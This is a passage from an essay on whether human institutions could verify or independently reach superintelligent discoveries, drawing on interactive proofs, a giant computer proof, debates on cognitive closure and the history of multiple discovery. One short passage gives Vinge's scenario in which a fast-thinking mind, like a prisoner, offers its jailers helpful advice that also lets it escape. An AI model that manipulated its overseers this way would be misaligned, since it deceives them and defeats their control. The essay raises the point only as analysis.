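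People who cannot find an answer may still be able to check one, even if it comes from a machine they don't trust. In one of Aaronson's examples, the wizard Merlin can compute anything but may be lying, and King Arthur has only ordinary abilities. Merlin claims that two networks of dots and lines are really different, and not the same network with the dots relabelled. With 10,000 dots, Arthur can't try every relabelling. Instead he questions Merlin:

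1. Arthur secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two networks.
2. He relabels its dots at random and shows Merlin the result.
3. Merlin has to say which network Arthur started from.
4. They repeat this with a new coin toss and a new relabelling.

If the networks are different, Merlin can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the relabelled copy contains no clue about which one Arthur chose, so Merlin has to guess and is right half the time. His chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

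This is an interactive proof, in which a checker with limited time and some random choices questions a much more powerful prover. The computer scientist Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that the technique works for exactly the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponential time. Theorists write this result as IP = PSPACE. One such problem is working out who wins from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size.

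The proof relies on a way to check a huge sum without adding it up. Suppose a formula has 100 variables, each of which can be 0 or 1, and the prover states the total of the formula over all 2^100 combinations. The checker eliminates one variable per round:

1. The prover sends a short formula that should show how the total depends on the first variable alone.
2. The checker puts in 0 and then 1, and makes sure that the two results add up to the stated total.
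3. The checker replaces the variable with a random number. The short formula now gives a new total, which the prover has to defend in the same way using the next variable.
4. When no variables are left, the checker puts all the random numbers into the original formula, calculates it once, and compares the result with the prover's last total.

A small example shows why lying fails. The formula 2xy + x + 1 has the values 1, 1, 2 and 4 for the four combinations of x and y, so the true total is 8. Suppose the prover claims 9. The true short formula for x, 4x + 2, gives 2 + 6 = 8, so the prover has to send a false one, such as 5x + 2, which gives 2 + 7 = 9. The checker then picks x = 10, where the false formula gives 52 and the true one gives 42, so the prover must now defend a total of 52.

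For that, the prover needs another false formula, perhaps 30y + 11 instead of the true 20y + 11. The checker picks y = 7, for which the false formula gives 221. But the original formula gives 151, so the checker catches the prover. The lie would have survived only if the true and false formulas agreed at one of the checker's random numbers. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so this is very unlikely when the checker chooses from a large range.

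To apply this to a game like Hex, theorists translate statements such as "there is a move" and "for every reply" into arithmetic, with extra rounds to keep the formulas short. A society could then confirm the winner without being able to work it out. So the fact that a machine can solve problems we can't doesn't by itself mean that we couldn't recognize the correct answers.

In the hardest cases the prover needs exponential time, which no real superintelligence would have either. The question must also be precise enough to turn into a formula, and Merlin must not be able to see Arthur's coin. Arthur learns very little. As Aaronson points out, Merlin only tells Arthur which network Arthur started from, which Arthur already knew. Arthur becomes confident that the networks are different, but he doesn't find out why, and he can't prove it to anyone else.

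### The 200-terabyte proof

Computers have checked a mathematical proof that nobody has read. It concerns Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) showed that this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but impossible for those from 1 to 7,825.

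There are about 10^2355 ways to colour 7,825 numbers, too many for a computer to try one by one. But once a few numbers have colours, the triples force the colours of many others, so a single contradiction rules out a huge group of colourings. One program divided the problem into a million cases, and another solved them. Heule and colleagues first expected this to take 300,000 processor hours, but they reduced it to 35,000 by improving the rules for dividing up the cases. Because the cases don't depend on one another, 800 processors finished in about two days, with almost none of the waiting that Amdahl's law describes.

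Anyone with a computer can check a valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 in about a second. The proof that none exists for 7,825 takes up almost 200 terabytes, and checking it took about 16,000 processor hours, nearly half as long as finding it. Another team rebuilt the proof and checked it with a formally verified program. According to *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016), solving the cases again took 508 processor days, and the verified check took 2,608. Checking takes much less computation than finding only when the proof is short, and this proof is a record of the entire search.

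At 25 characters a second, one person would need about 250,000 years to read the proof. If all 8 billion people split it up, they could finish in 17 minutes, but still nobody would understand why the theorem is true. Heule and colleagues say that, from a human point of view, such proofs are a giant heap of random information. Confidence in the result depends on the checking program and on the translation of the problem into logic, which took 19 lines of code that people can read.

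Part of the explanation is known. Every valid red-blue colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 gives 5,180 and 5,865 one colour and 625 and 7,800 the other. Each pair forms a Pythagorean triple with 7,825, so either colour for 7,825 would make a triple all one colour. But only the computer's case-by-case search shows that those four numbers must be coloured this way.

Dean and Naibo classify the result as brute-force search, and don't think it shows that computers have made finding proofs easier in general. People wrote the program's rules for choosing cases, so the result falls within the unaided human baseline or close to its edge. Human institutions can therefore already produce and confirm a proof that nobody understands. This would be a lasting difference in understanding only if no readable proof exists, and Heule and colleagues leave that question open. They suspect that a similar limit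 exists for any number of colours. But they think that if the only proofs are like theirs, and grow rapidly with each added colour, the general statement might be true but unprovable from the axioms mathematicians now use.

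## Are there ideas that human minds cannot grasp?

The 200-terabyte proof is too long for anyone to read, but anyone who knows the rules can follow any single step. Some philosophers think there are also ideas that people couldn't grasp even if they fitted on one page, because human minds can't form the concepts in them. A superintelligence that had those concepts could understand ideas that we couldn't, however much time we had.

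### A thousand dog years

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described two kinds of superhuman mind. One, "weak superhumanity", is a human-like mind that runs fast, much like Bostrom's speed superintelligence. Vinge thought even this would be hard to control. If a prisoner thinks a million times faster than his jailers, each of their minutes gives him almost two years to plan, and he can eventually offer them helpful advice that also lets him escape.

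Vinge wrote that "strong superhumanity" would be more than a human-level mind running faster. To show the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight.

Most people will say that a dog could learn for a thousand years without having any insights, and there is some evidence for this. The world's several hundred million dogs together live about a thousand years every minute, without any insights that we know of. But each puppy starts more or less where its mother did, so this is weaker evidence than one dog learning for a thousand years would be.

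Even if a dog's mind could never reach a human insight by running faster, speed might still be enough for people. Vinge admits that he can't say exactly what strong superhumanity would be like, and his account of how people surpassed other animals is largely about speed. Animals adapt through natural selection, while people can imagine what would happen if they tried something, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. He adds that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it first. Bostrom's poodles needed no rewiring to execute a genius's program, so Vinge must mean a dog that has the insight itself.

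### Cognitive closure

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, the philosopher Colin McGinn tried to identify a particular truth that people can't grasp. He calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to grasp that property or theory. A rat's mind may be closed to something a monkey can think about, and a monkey's mind is presumably closed to the electron.

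McGinn illustrates this with an imaginary mind whose concepts are all copies of things it has perceived. Such a mind could think about kettles and steam but not about atoms. It might wonder why water boils, but it would never understand, because the explanation involves atoms.

He believes that people are in this position when they ask how the brain produces conscious experience. His argument runs roughly as follows:

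1. Some natural property of the brain explains consciousness.
2. People can't find this property by introspection, which shows them their experiences but not how those experiences depend on the brain.
3. They can't perceive it in the brain, because the senses present things laid out in space, and nothing laid out in space seems to explain an experience.
4. They can't infer it from what they perceive. People form concepts of unseen things by extending their concepts of seen ones, as when they think of a molecule as a very small object, so physical observations only ever lead them to more physical properties.
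5. Human minds are therefore closed to the property.

McGinn thinks the long history of failure on this problem is suggestive but not conclusive, so the argument depends mostly on the fourth step. That step is a generalisation about how people invent concepts, and McGinn himself notes an exception, since mathematical concepts don't seem to come from perception or introspection. Physicists already use mathematics to describe things that nobody can picture. McGinn has to assume that no future science of the brain could do the same for consciousness.

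Even if McGinn is right, a superintelligence might have the same limit. He says a large increase in general intelligence would not remove it. In his view, our descendants could have enormous frontal lobes and still fail if they still formed their concepts of the world from perception and introspection. A machine that learned about brains from cameras and scanners might fail for the same reason.

McGinn calls a problem relatively closed if some kinds of mind could solve it and others couldn't, and absolutely closed if no possible mind could. He wouldn't be surprised if the problem of consciousness were absolutely closed. In that case, neither people nor superintelligences could solve it. The only mind he can imagine solving it would think about brains and experiences as we think about numbers, without starting from perception.

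### Problems and mysteries

McGinn took the general idea from the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Chomsky separates problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they aren't. He considers it a truism that human minds have limits, because they are biological organs. Fodor argues, without relying on biology, that any finite mind has a built-in structure that restricts what it can represent, so there must be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think" (quoted in Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020, *The end of science?*).

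But Fodor's argument applies to a superintelligence too, since it would be a finite mind with a structure. The argument implies that each mind misses something, not that the more intelligent mind can think everything the other can and more. In *Too hard for our kind of mind?*, his review of McGinn's book in the London Review of Books, Fodor wrote that we may not be smart enough for the problem of consciousness, or may be smart in the wrong way. A superintelligence could also be smart in the wrong way for some problems, and miss ideas that people find easy.

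Pinker gives an evolutionary reason to expect limits. Our ancestors didn't need to understand the universe to have children, and natural selection would not have favored brainpower they didn't need. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replies in The Conversation's *Human intelligence* that human brains didn't evolve to discover their own origins, yet humans discovered them anyway.

Boudry imagines alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. They would have found people with no writing, no mathematics and mostly false beliefs about the stars and diseases, and might have reported that most of the cosmos was beyond human understanding. People today have much the same biology, yet they know about viruses and black holes. An observer can therefore badly misjudge a mind by what it has achieved so far. But the example doesn't show that human minds can grasp every idea, because our past successes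 include only the ideas we could grasp.

### Can we understand a question but not its answer?

In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, Daniel Dennett (1991) accepts that some phenomena might always be beyond human understanding, but McGinn's example of the monkey doesn't convince him. The monkey can't understand the answers to questions about electrons, but it can't understand the questions either, so it isn't baffled by them. People do understand the question of how brains produce consciousness. Dennett asks McGinn for one example of a creature that definitely understands a question and definitely could never understand the answer.

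Such examples aren't easy to find. McGinn mentions children, who may see a problem before they can formulate its solution, but they gain that ability as they grow up. The colouring problem in the last section is a better candidate. Anyone can understand the question, and if no short proof exists, people will never understand why the answer is no. But the obstacle there is the length of the proof, and McGinn needs a case where people lack a necessary concept.

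Dennett's challenge also leaves out the questions we can't ask. If there are concepts that human minds can't form, we shouldn't expect to be baffled by them, just as the monkey isn't. A superintelligence could be answering questions that have never occurred to us. Boudry admits that nobody can rule out such "unknown unknowns", but he thinks it is arrogant to presume that some will always remain unknown. It would be just as presumptuous to assume that we will eventually discover them all.

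### Universal explainers

Deutsch holds that people can understand anything that any other being can. In *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he divides the question into hardware and software. The hardware part is again the argument from computability, but he adds that people can use technology to overcome their limits on speed and memory. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use it to speed up their own thinking.

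The software part of the question is whether some concepts are inherently beyond human comprehension. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that extraterrestrials might understand something beyond quantum mechanics that we can't, just as apes can't understand quantum mechanics. Deutsch replies that if special brain circuits gave the extraterrestrials this ability, those circuits would be a kind of computer, so engineers could build a device that sends the same signals and connect it to a human brain, giving that person the missing ability.

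That reply may be correct, but it takes people outside the unaided human baseline.

Deutsch also thinks that surgeons could in principle give an ape a fully human intellect by making intricate changes to its neurons, because the ape's hardware is probably good enough. If he is right, the important difference between apes and people is the program their brains run. An ape can't acquire the human program by studying, and a superintelligence might have a program that we couldn't acquire that way either.

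So Deutsch needs a separate reason to think that no program could surpass the human one except in speed and memory. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that if some things were explicable only to superhumans, the world would not really be explicable, and that believing such things exist is much like believing in the supernatural. But something can be explicable even if some minds can't understand the explanation. McGinn, for example, says that consciousness has an ordinary natural explanation that humans happen to be unable to grasp.

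Fodor, one of the pessimists, doubts that an explanation only God could understand would differ from no explanation at all. But if a machine understood the explanation, people might observe a difference, because the machine might make predictions or build devices that people couldn't.

### Could everyone learn quantum computing?

Patel tests Deutsch's view against a survey in which 21% to 24% of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy. He describes people at this level as unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip, and asks whether they could learn about quantum computing, the field Deutsch founded.

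Deutsch says that anyone without brain damage could learn physics, and he thinks a quarter of the population is too many for brain damage to explain. He compares the others to a man who would like to speak Mandarin but doesn't want it enough to do the work. Some of Deutsch's own relatives had no wish to learn a foreign language until they had to emigrate, and then they learned one quickly. People who can't read a driving licence would have more to learn than a language, because they may also lack the habits of thought that physics requires, but he considers this a difference in culture.

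Patel objects that the IQ scores of identical twins who grow up in different families have a correlation of about 0.8, roughly the same as when people take the test on two different days. Deutsch suggests that parents may respond to some trait the twins share, perhaps an aspect of their appearance, that no researcher has thought to measure. Patel finds it odd that every researcher could miss a trait that affects how parents in different homes treat a child.

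Patel makes the stronger case here, but the twin studies don't settle his original question because they measure how scores differ among people with ordinary upbringings. Nobody has given adults who struggle to read good teachers and a strong motive for forty years, then tested them on quantum computing. Deutsch's position also has a weakness. He can explain any failure by saying that the student lacked the background or didn't want to learn enough, so it is hard to think of a result that he would have to count against his view.

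Patel first asked whether such a person could create the theory of quantum computing, and later whether they could learn it. Deutsch answered "yes" to the question about learning. A society could have unlimited reach even if most of its members did not, because they don't all need to create theories, or even learn them. But if some healthy adults could never learn quantum computing, then humans would differ in which ideas they can grasp, and it would be surprising if the most intelligent people alive could grasp every idea.

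### Pencils, instruments and colleagues

Both sides so far have mostly discussed single minds. Boudry and his co-authors point out that many of the limits in the debate are limits of a brain without tools. Nobody can sense ultraviolet light, ultrasound or gravitational waves unaided, but instruments turn all of these into forms people can perceive. According to Boudry and his co-authors, writing, mathematics and computers extend thought in the same way. Dennett doubts that our brains could grasp even long division without pencil and paper.

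One of their examples is the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Nobody can picture it as they picture a cube, but people can work out how many corners and edges it has on paper. Each corner of a square can be written as a list of two digits, each 0 or 1, and each corner of a cube as a list of three. A tesseract's corners are lists of four, so it has 2⁴ = 16 of them. An edge joins two corners whose lists differ in one place. Each corner therefore has four edges, and since every edge has two ends, there are 16 × 4 / 2 = 32 edges.

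Having a true theory is different from grasping it intuitively. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, accuse McGinn of confusing the two. McGinn describes how our heads spin when we think about consciousness, and concludes that we can never have the correct theory. Vlerick and Boudry reply that people might find the theory and still be unable to make intuitive sense of it. Quantum mechanics may already be an example. Its predictions are extremely accurate, but the physicist Richard Feynman said that nobody understands it. If consciousness were like that, people could find the same theory as a superintelligence but would lack its intuitive understanding.

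The objection to McGinn is good, but quantum mechanics is a fairly mild case of an idea that people can't grasp. Physicists can't picture a particle in two places, but they can solve the equations, notice mistakes in each other's work and think of new experiments. In that sense they understand the theory well enough to have found it. A theory that nobody could work with even mathematically would be much harder to discover. Vlerick and Boudry concede that they have shown only that McGinn's argument doesn't establish a limit, not that people can reach every truth.

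Boudry and colleagues go further and ask anyone who calls a problem unsolvable to show that no combination of tools would bring us closer to solving it. That is a reasonable demand of McGinn, who claims to know that we cannot solve the problem of consciousness. But someone who claims that human society could solve everything has just as much to prove, because endlessly many combinations of tools don't guarantee one that works, and the tools must also stay within the baseline.

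They think that if science does have a limit, it will probably feel like a slowdown, with each advance requiring more effort than the last but no point at which progress becomes impossible. People would then need more effort than a superintelligence to make the same advances, but nobody could identify a particular idea as the first one out of reach.

### Chimps with libraries

The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, disputes the common claim that a superintelligence will be to us as we are to chimpanzees. He thinks people who make it misunderstand how we came to differ from chimpanzees. He agrees that individual people are better at many mental tasks, but chimpanzees beat them at some, including certain tests of working memory. He attributes the enormous difference in achievement to symbolic language and to technology that each generation improves, both of which only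 people have.

Vinding calls these steps "zero-to-one" and says that much of what they brought can happen only once. Once a species can accurately predict the motions of the planets, for example, it can only refine its predictions. He also stresses that most of the change happened between early humans and modern ones, long after our ancestors had separated from those of chimpanzees. Early humans presumably had about the same potential to learn science as we do, but nobody could teach it to them.

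This is a strong objection to attributing the whole difference between a chimpanzee and a physicist to their brains, since much of it is due to libraries and teachers. But a child from 40,000 years ago could probably have learned physics at a modern school, and a chimpanzee could not. Vinding himself says that any educated human can learn a good deal about the universe, while no chimpanzee can. Individual ability therefore determines who can use the culture, even if culture explains most of what they achieve with it.

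*Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the companion website to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that intelligence isn't a single number but argues that there is still a clear qualitative gap between people and chimpanzees, and that a similar one could open between AI and people. Vinding's argument doesn't exclude this. Language can be invented for the first time only once, but there may be other abilities that humans lack entirely. Before language existed, nobody could have said that they lacked it. Likewise, nobody can now say what the next ability would be or give evidence that it exists, so it is pure speculation.

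Vinding also cites the economist Robin Hanson and the writer Ramez Naam, who argue that people can understand a good deal about minds much greater than their own. Naam's example is a computer built around a star. He can calculate limits on how much it could compute, and he knows that signals between two such computers can't travel faster than light. A goldfish knows nothing comparable about us. But knowing what limits a superintelligence doesn't mean we could understand its theories, just as a person can measure a library and count its books without being able to read them.

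Finally, Vinding uses chess to question the idea that all people are bunched together on the scale of intelligence, with machines far above. On the usual rating scale, a beginner starts at around 300 points and the highest human rating ever is 2,882. He cites estimates of around 3,600 for perfect play, so the best human would then be much closer to perfection than to a beginner. He grants that chess is only one limited game. Perfect play also sets a limit on chess performance, and we have no reason to think that mathematics or engineering has a limit similarly close to the best human performance.

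### Is language the last threshold?

Some people accept that language was a great leap but think no comparable leap is left. They argue that once a species can describe anything in words and symbols, a more intelligent species can only describe things faster or in greater detail. Dennett makes a related point against Chomsky and Fodor, who have both praised the human ability to understand endlessly many sentences. He asks why those sentences wouldn't include the ones that state the solution to the problem of consciousness.

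A language that can express infinitely many ideas may still not be able to express all of them. With ten digits, a person can write any whole number, but can't write a half until somebody invents a notation for fractions. People did invent one, and later added negative numbers and many other kinds. This supports Deutsch, because whenever people have noticed that their language was too weak for a thought, they have managed to extend it. But they could only have noticed this weakness when somebody was already close to having the thought.

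Even if language places no limit on the ideas people can grasp, their finite working memory may. Suppose a theory has twelve parts. If the parts affect one another only in pairs, a patient person can work through all 66 pairs on paper. But if the outcome depends on exactly which parts are present, there are 4,096 combinations. A notebook could hold them all, but someone reading them one at a time may never see the pattern.

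When an idea has too many parts to hold in mind at once, people usually group the parts and name the group. An economist can say "inflation" and reason about millions of prices as one thing. Nobody has shown that every true theory divides into pieces small enough for a human mind. If one doesn't, people could still write it down, calculate with it and test its predictions, but no individual could see why it was right.

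They would also have trouble finding it. Mathematicians choose what to try next partly by seeing how the pieces of a problem fit together, and when they can't see this, they rely more on blind search. A limit on what people can hold in mind would therefore make some discoveries take far more work, even if people could record the results on paper. Deutsch accepts that memory is a real limit, but says we can always add more. Notebooks add storage but don't increase how much a person can think about at once. A brain implant might do both, but it is outside the baseline.

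### What nobody in the group understands

Perhaps a group can understand things that no single member can. Boudry and colleagues say that probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs particle, but that the scientific community does. Dennett calls this "distributed comprehension" and thinks we resist the idea only because we admire the lone genius who has worked everything out.

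The philosopher John Hardwig raised the same issue in his 1985 article "Epistemic Dependence". One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have produced all the evidence for its result. Hardwig saw two ways to describe such cases. Either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, by relying on others who do, or the knowledge belongs to the community and not to any one person in it.

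Suppose the forty-page proof combines four fields of mathematics, and four specialists each understand ten pages. Each proves a short statement that the next one uses. Together they can answer questions about any page, repair mistakes and explain their own parts to students. It seems fair to say the group understands the proof, especially if a fifth mathematician knows the four statements and sees why they lead to the result.

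Dividing a proof among specialists works because the parts connect through short statements. If a proof succeeds because of how hundreds of details on different pages interact, each specialist may understand their own part while nobody understands the whole. Dividing the work more finely would not help, just as it would not help with the 200-terabyte proof.

Groups also depend on trust, as Hardwig emphasised. When two specialists write different parts of a proof, the second uses the first's statement without being able to judge it. If they mean slightly different things by the same word, each can be right about their own part while the whole proof is wrong. A proof checker can find this error, but most theories and plans have no equivalent.

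### The medieval air conditioner

People may be able to tell that an idea works even if they can't understand it. An example by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Cognitive uncontainability* on the online reference work Arbital, suggests a limit to this. People in the 11th century who want to cool a house can see that running cold river water over its surfaces might help. But if they see only a sketch of an air conditioner, with no demonstration or explanation of how it works, they can't recognize it as a solution.

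A medieval builder who doesn't know how pressure affects temperature has no reason to expect a pump to cool anything. In an air conditioner, a pump compresses a gas, which makes it hot. The machine releases that heat outdoors and then lets the pressure drop, which makes the fluid inside cold enough to cool the room. Arbital says that a plan that relies on facts we don't know is beyond us in a stronger sense than a chess program's next move. We can't predict the move, but we understand the rules that make it good, whereas the builder lacks the facts that make the air conditioner work.

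But the builder has the same kind of brain as the engineer, so they differ in knowledge, not in the quality of their minds. A good teacher could explain the machine to him, just as chess grandmasters have learned ideas from the program AlphaZero. Without a teacher, his descendants worked it out in about nine centuries. The example shows that people at a given time can fail to recognise a good plan, but by itself it gives no reason to think that any plan will remain unrecognisable forever.

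The builder can also judge the sketch more easily, without any theory, by building the machine and seeing whether the room gets cooler. In general, people can confirm that a design works without understanding it if they can build it, its effects appear soon, and they know what to measure.

In the 11th century he would fail at the first of these. He would have no electricity, no precisely made pump and no suitable gas, so the plan would have to explain how to make all three, and how to make the tools needed for that. He would have to trust the plan through years of expensive work before he felt any cold air.

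Other plans can be carried out, but the results come too late to help people decide whether to adopt them. A government that follows a fifty-year economic plan to find out whether it is good learns the answer only after living with the consequences. It also gets only one trial, so it can't tell what would have happened under a different plan. When a plan could cause a catastrophe, even one failure is unacceptable.

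Measurement can also mislead people if they measure the wrong thing. From around 1930, manufacturers filled many cooling machines with chlorofluorocarbons, gases that seemed safe because they didn't burn or poison anyone. The machines would have passed any test of whether they cooled a room. Chemists didn't warn until 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. Builders who don't understand a design can check for the effect they asked for, but they may not know which other effects to look for.

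The reply also assumes that the builder already has the sketch. A society without a superintelligence has to find the design itself among countless sketches of pumps and pipes that do nothing useful. It can't build them all, so it has to recognise a promising one before testing it. Medieval builders couldn't have recognised the design for an air conditioner. That became possible after other people, most of whom weren't trying to cool a house, found out how gases behave.

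## The historical record: would others have made the same discoveries?

Two people discovered one of the facts that medieval builders lacked, the law relating a gas's pressure to its volume. Robert Boyle published it in 1662, and Edme Mariotte published it in France in 1676, apparently without knowing of Boyle's work. If Boyle had died in childhood, physicists would probably have had the law fourteen years later.

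Many people imagine a superintelligence as a scientist who is to Einstein as Einstein is to everyone else. If other scientists would soon have found whatever Einstein found, a result that seems to need one exceptional mind may only need more people or more years. This is an argument by analogy, because every discoverer in the historical record is human. The record can show that one person could have made another's discoveries, but we have to guess whether people could also match a machine that is better than all of them.

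### Lists of multiple discoveries

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list, drawn from histories of science and technology, of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. For example, four people discovered sunspots in 1611, and five arrived at the conservation of energy between 1843 and 1847. Ogburn concluded that inventions depend mainly on what a society already has, so once it has the boat and the steam engine, somebody will build a steamboat. He saw little point in listing things invented only once as counterevidence, since nobody has a reason to reinvent what everyone already knows about.

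Some entries are weaker evidence than they look. The list gives five discoverers of ether as an anaesthetic, but two of them, both in London, first used it in December 1846, after a letter from Boston had described an operation with ether there. The list also includes the false theory that the skull consists of modified vertebrae, which Goethe and the naturalist Lorenz Oken both proposed. Two people can reach the same idea because they share a habit of thought, so agreement between human minds is poor evidence about what other kinds of mind would find.

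In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton called a discovery that several people make a "multiple" and one that only one person makes a "singleton". He went further than Ogburn by hypothesizing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a page on his work), so singletons are what need explaining. The physicist Henry Cavendish, for example, left many results unpublished, and other people later rediscovered them. Merton also went through some 400 of Lord Kelvin's papers and counted at least 32 of Kelvin's discoveries that others also made, about 30 people in all.

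Merton's hypothesis is hard to refute. A second discoverer supports it, and if there isn't one, Merton can say there would have been if the first hadn't announced the discovery. Kelvin's 30 rivals also included Hermann von Helmholtz and Cavendish, so they don't show that scientists of ordinary talent would have been enough to make his discoveries.

Merton later became more careful about the word "inevitable". In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) points out that we know who solved a problem but usually not how many others worked on it and failed. We therefore can't say how many scientists, of what ability, a problem needs. He describes a genius as equivalent to a considerable number of lesser scientists, who would eventually make the same discoveries between them. If he is right, a genius reduces the number of people and years a discovery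 takes, but doesn't discover anything that other scientists couldn't eventually discover.

### How often does it happen?

A list of 148 discoveries that more than one person made independently doesn't show how many discoveries only one person made. Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, therefore started from a fixed set of about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970, taken from a Wikipedia timeline. He found that 105 of them (55%) had some kind of parallel effort, and that for 72 (38%) at least two efforts succeeded or nearly did. He often had to judge whether the inventors had worked independently.

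For ordinary research the figure is far lower. Hill and Stein (2024), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used a databank where biologists deposit protein structures, usually in confidence, before they publish. The deposits show when two teams have finished the same work without knowing of each other. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reports that this happened for 2.9% of proteins. He gets a similar number from a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% of whom said somebody had already beaten them to their current project. That implies about 2.5% per project if the average project was half finished.

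Clancy then asks what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If the chance that somebody else publishes it stays at 2% to 3% a year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is 54% to 67%. Over the 500 years we allowed for the forty-page proof, the chance that nobody finds it falls below one in 20,000. But at 0.1% a year, which some of his sources would support, that chance is still 61%. These figures assume a constant rate. Clancy notes that the rate could rise as researchers fill in the field around the gap, or fall as they move on. It could also fall if each new result keeps requiring more research than the last.

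Potter and Clancy reach such different numbers partly because important problems attract more people. In the protein data, the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Clancy concludes that there is plenty of redundancy in the search for major ideas but little in the search for minor ones. The important ideas at risk of being missed are those whose importance nobody can see in advance. Potter thinks this risk may be small, because his set includes some inventions whose importance people recognised only later, but he calls this weak evidence.

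### Simonton's models and the discoveries nobody made

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton modelled multiples as the result of chance. Suppose many researchers each have a small chance of making a given discovery, and that discoveries have μ discoverers on average. Then the share of discoveries with exactly k discoverers is μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!, a formula known as the Poisson distribution. Simonton collected 579 multiples and found that an average of about 0.8 fitted them well:

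| Number of discoverers | Recorded cases | Poisson model, μ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no record possible | 1,361 |
| 1 | not counted | 1,088 |
| 2 | 449 | 435 |
| 3 | 104 | 116 |
| 4 | 18 | 23 |
| 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

The model seems to contradict Merton. If every discovery became almost certain when its time came, we would expect many to have five or ten discoverers, but most multiples have only two. Taken literally, the first row means that for every 1,667 discoveries people made, they missed 1,361.

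But the first row is a guess about discoveries that left no trace, made by extending a curve fitted to discoveries with two or more discoverers. In 1986 Simonton simulated six versions of the model, with changes such as letting researchers hear about each other's successes and failures. The versions produced the same distribution of multiples but different numbers of discoveries that nobody made. This could happen because the first solution to a problem can keep other people from solving it. If it stops nine others who would have succeeded, the historical record shows one discoverer for a problem that was almost certain to be solved.

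The curve can also be wrong in the other direction. If there were a million more discoveries that no human could make, the numbers in the middle column would stay the same, because those discoveries would have no discoverers. So we can't learn how much human institutions miss from a count of multiples, however large. We can learn it only when somebody makes a discovery late or an outsider makes it first, as machines did in Go, where the quality of human play had hardly changed for decades.

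### Late and lost discoveries

A late discovery is one that people could have made much earlier. Crawford (2022) argues that an invention's lateness needs explaining only if the invention was already technically possible and had a market. Few inventions seem to have been very late. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) describes how Potter used the AI model Claude to assess whether a wide range of inventions could have come earlier, and found that most could not. Powered flight, for instance, needed a light enough engine, which puts the earliest feasible date in the late 1880s, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. These are an AI's judgements about history, so they are only a rough guide.

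General anaesthesia is one of the exceptions. The German botanist Valerius Cordus described how to make ether in 1540. In 1800 the chemist Humphry Davy, who had been inhaling nitrous oxide, suggested that surgeons might use it against pain. Nobody followed this up for decades, although people breathed both substances for fun at parties. The American doctor C. W. Long operated with ether in 1842 but didn't publish, and the dentist William Morton demonstrated it in Boston in October 1846.

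Anaesthesia was therefore at least 40 years late, and perhaps 300. It is still on the 1922 list, because several people arrived at it within a few years of each other. A multiple shows that people were close to an idea at the same time, but not that they found it as soon as they could have.

Gregor Mendel, a friar in Moravia, crossed peas with round seeds and peas with wrinkled ones. The first generation had only round seeds, but the next had 5,474 round and 1,850 wrinkled, a ratio of almost exactly 3 to 1. He explained this by supposing that each plant carries two factors for a trait and passes one of them on at random. He published in 1866 in a journal that went to more than a hundred libraries, but almost nobody saw what the paper meant until 1900, when Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns published similar results and drew attention to it.

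Charles Darwin had come close to Mendel's discovery. He crossed two kinds of snapdragon and in the second generation counted 88 plants of one kind, 37 of the other and two in between, but he didn't treat the ratio as a clue. For 34 years, biologists had Mendel's theory in print and people able to check it, but they didn't use it. Before a society can use a correct theory that has been written down, someone must pick it out from everything else in print.

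The cure for scurvy shows that a society can lose a discovery after using it. In 1747 James Lind, a ship's surgeon, gave each of six pairs of sick sailors a different remedy, and the pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. He published this in 1753, but he recommended preserving the juice by boiling it down, which destroys most of its vitamin C. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice in 1795, and scurvy almost disappeared from the fleet.

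In the 1860s the navy changed to West Indian limes, which are also sour but protect much less against scurvy. Hardly anyone noticed, because steamships had made voyages short enough for sailors to stay healthy anyway. Then polar explorers got scurvy although their ships carried lime juice, and many doctors blamed tainted meat. The doctor on Robert Scott's Antarctic expedition of 1901 to 1904 believed this, and his men got scurvy. Researchers began to recover the lost knowledge in 1907, when two Norwegians happened to produce the disease in guinea pigs, one of the few animals that, like us, can't make their own vitamin C. Chemists identified the vitamin in 1932.

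The navy had confirmed that the remedy worked without understanding why, and it kept working until someone changed an ingredient. A society that received a design from a machine and could test it but not understand it would run the same risk every time it substituted a part.

We know about all three discoveries only because someone eventually made them. If nobody had ever tried ether on a patient, ether anesthesia wouldn't be on any list of late inventions.

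### How long would general relativity have taken?

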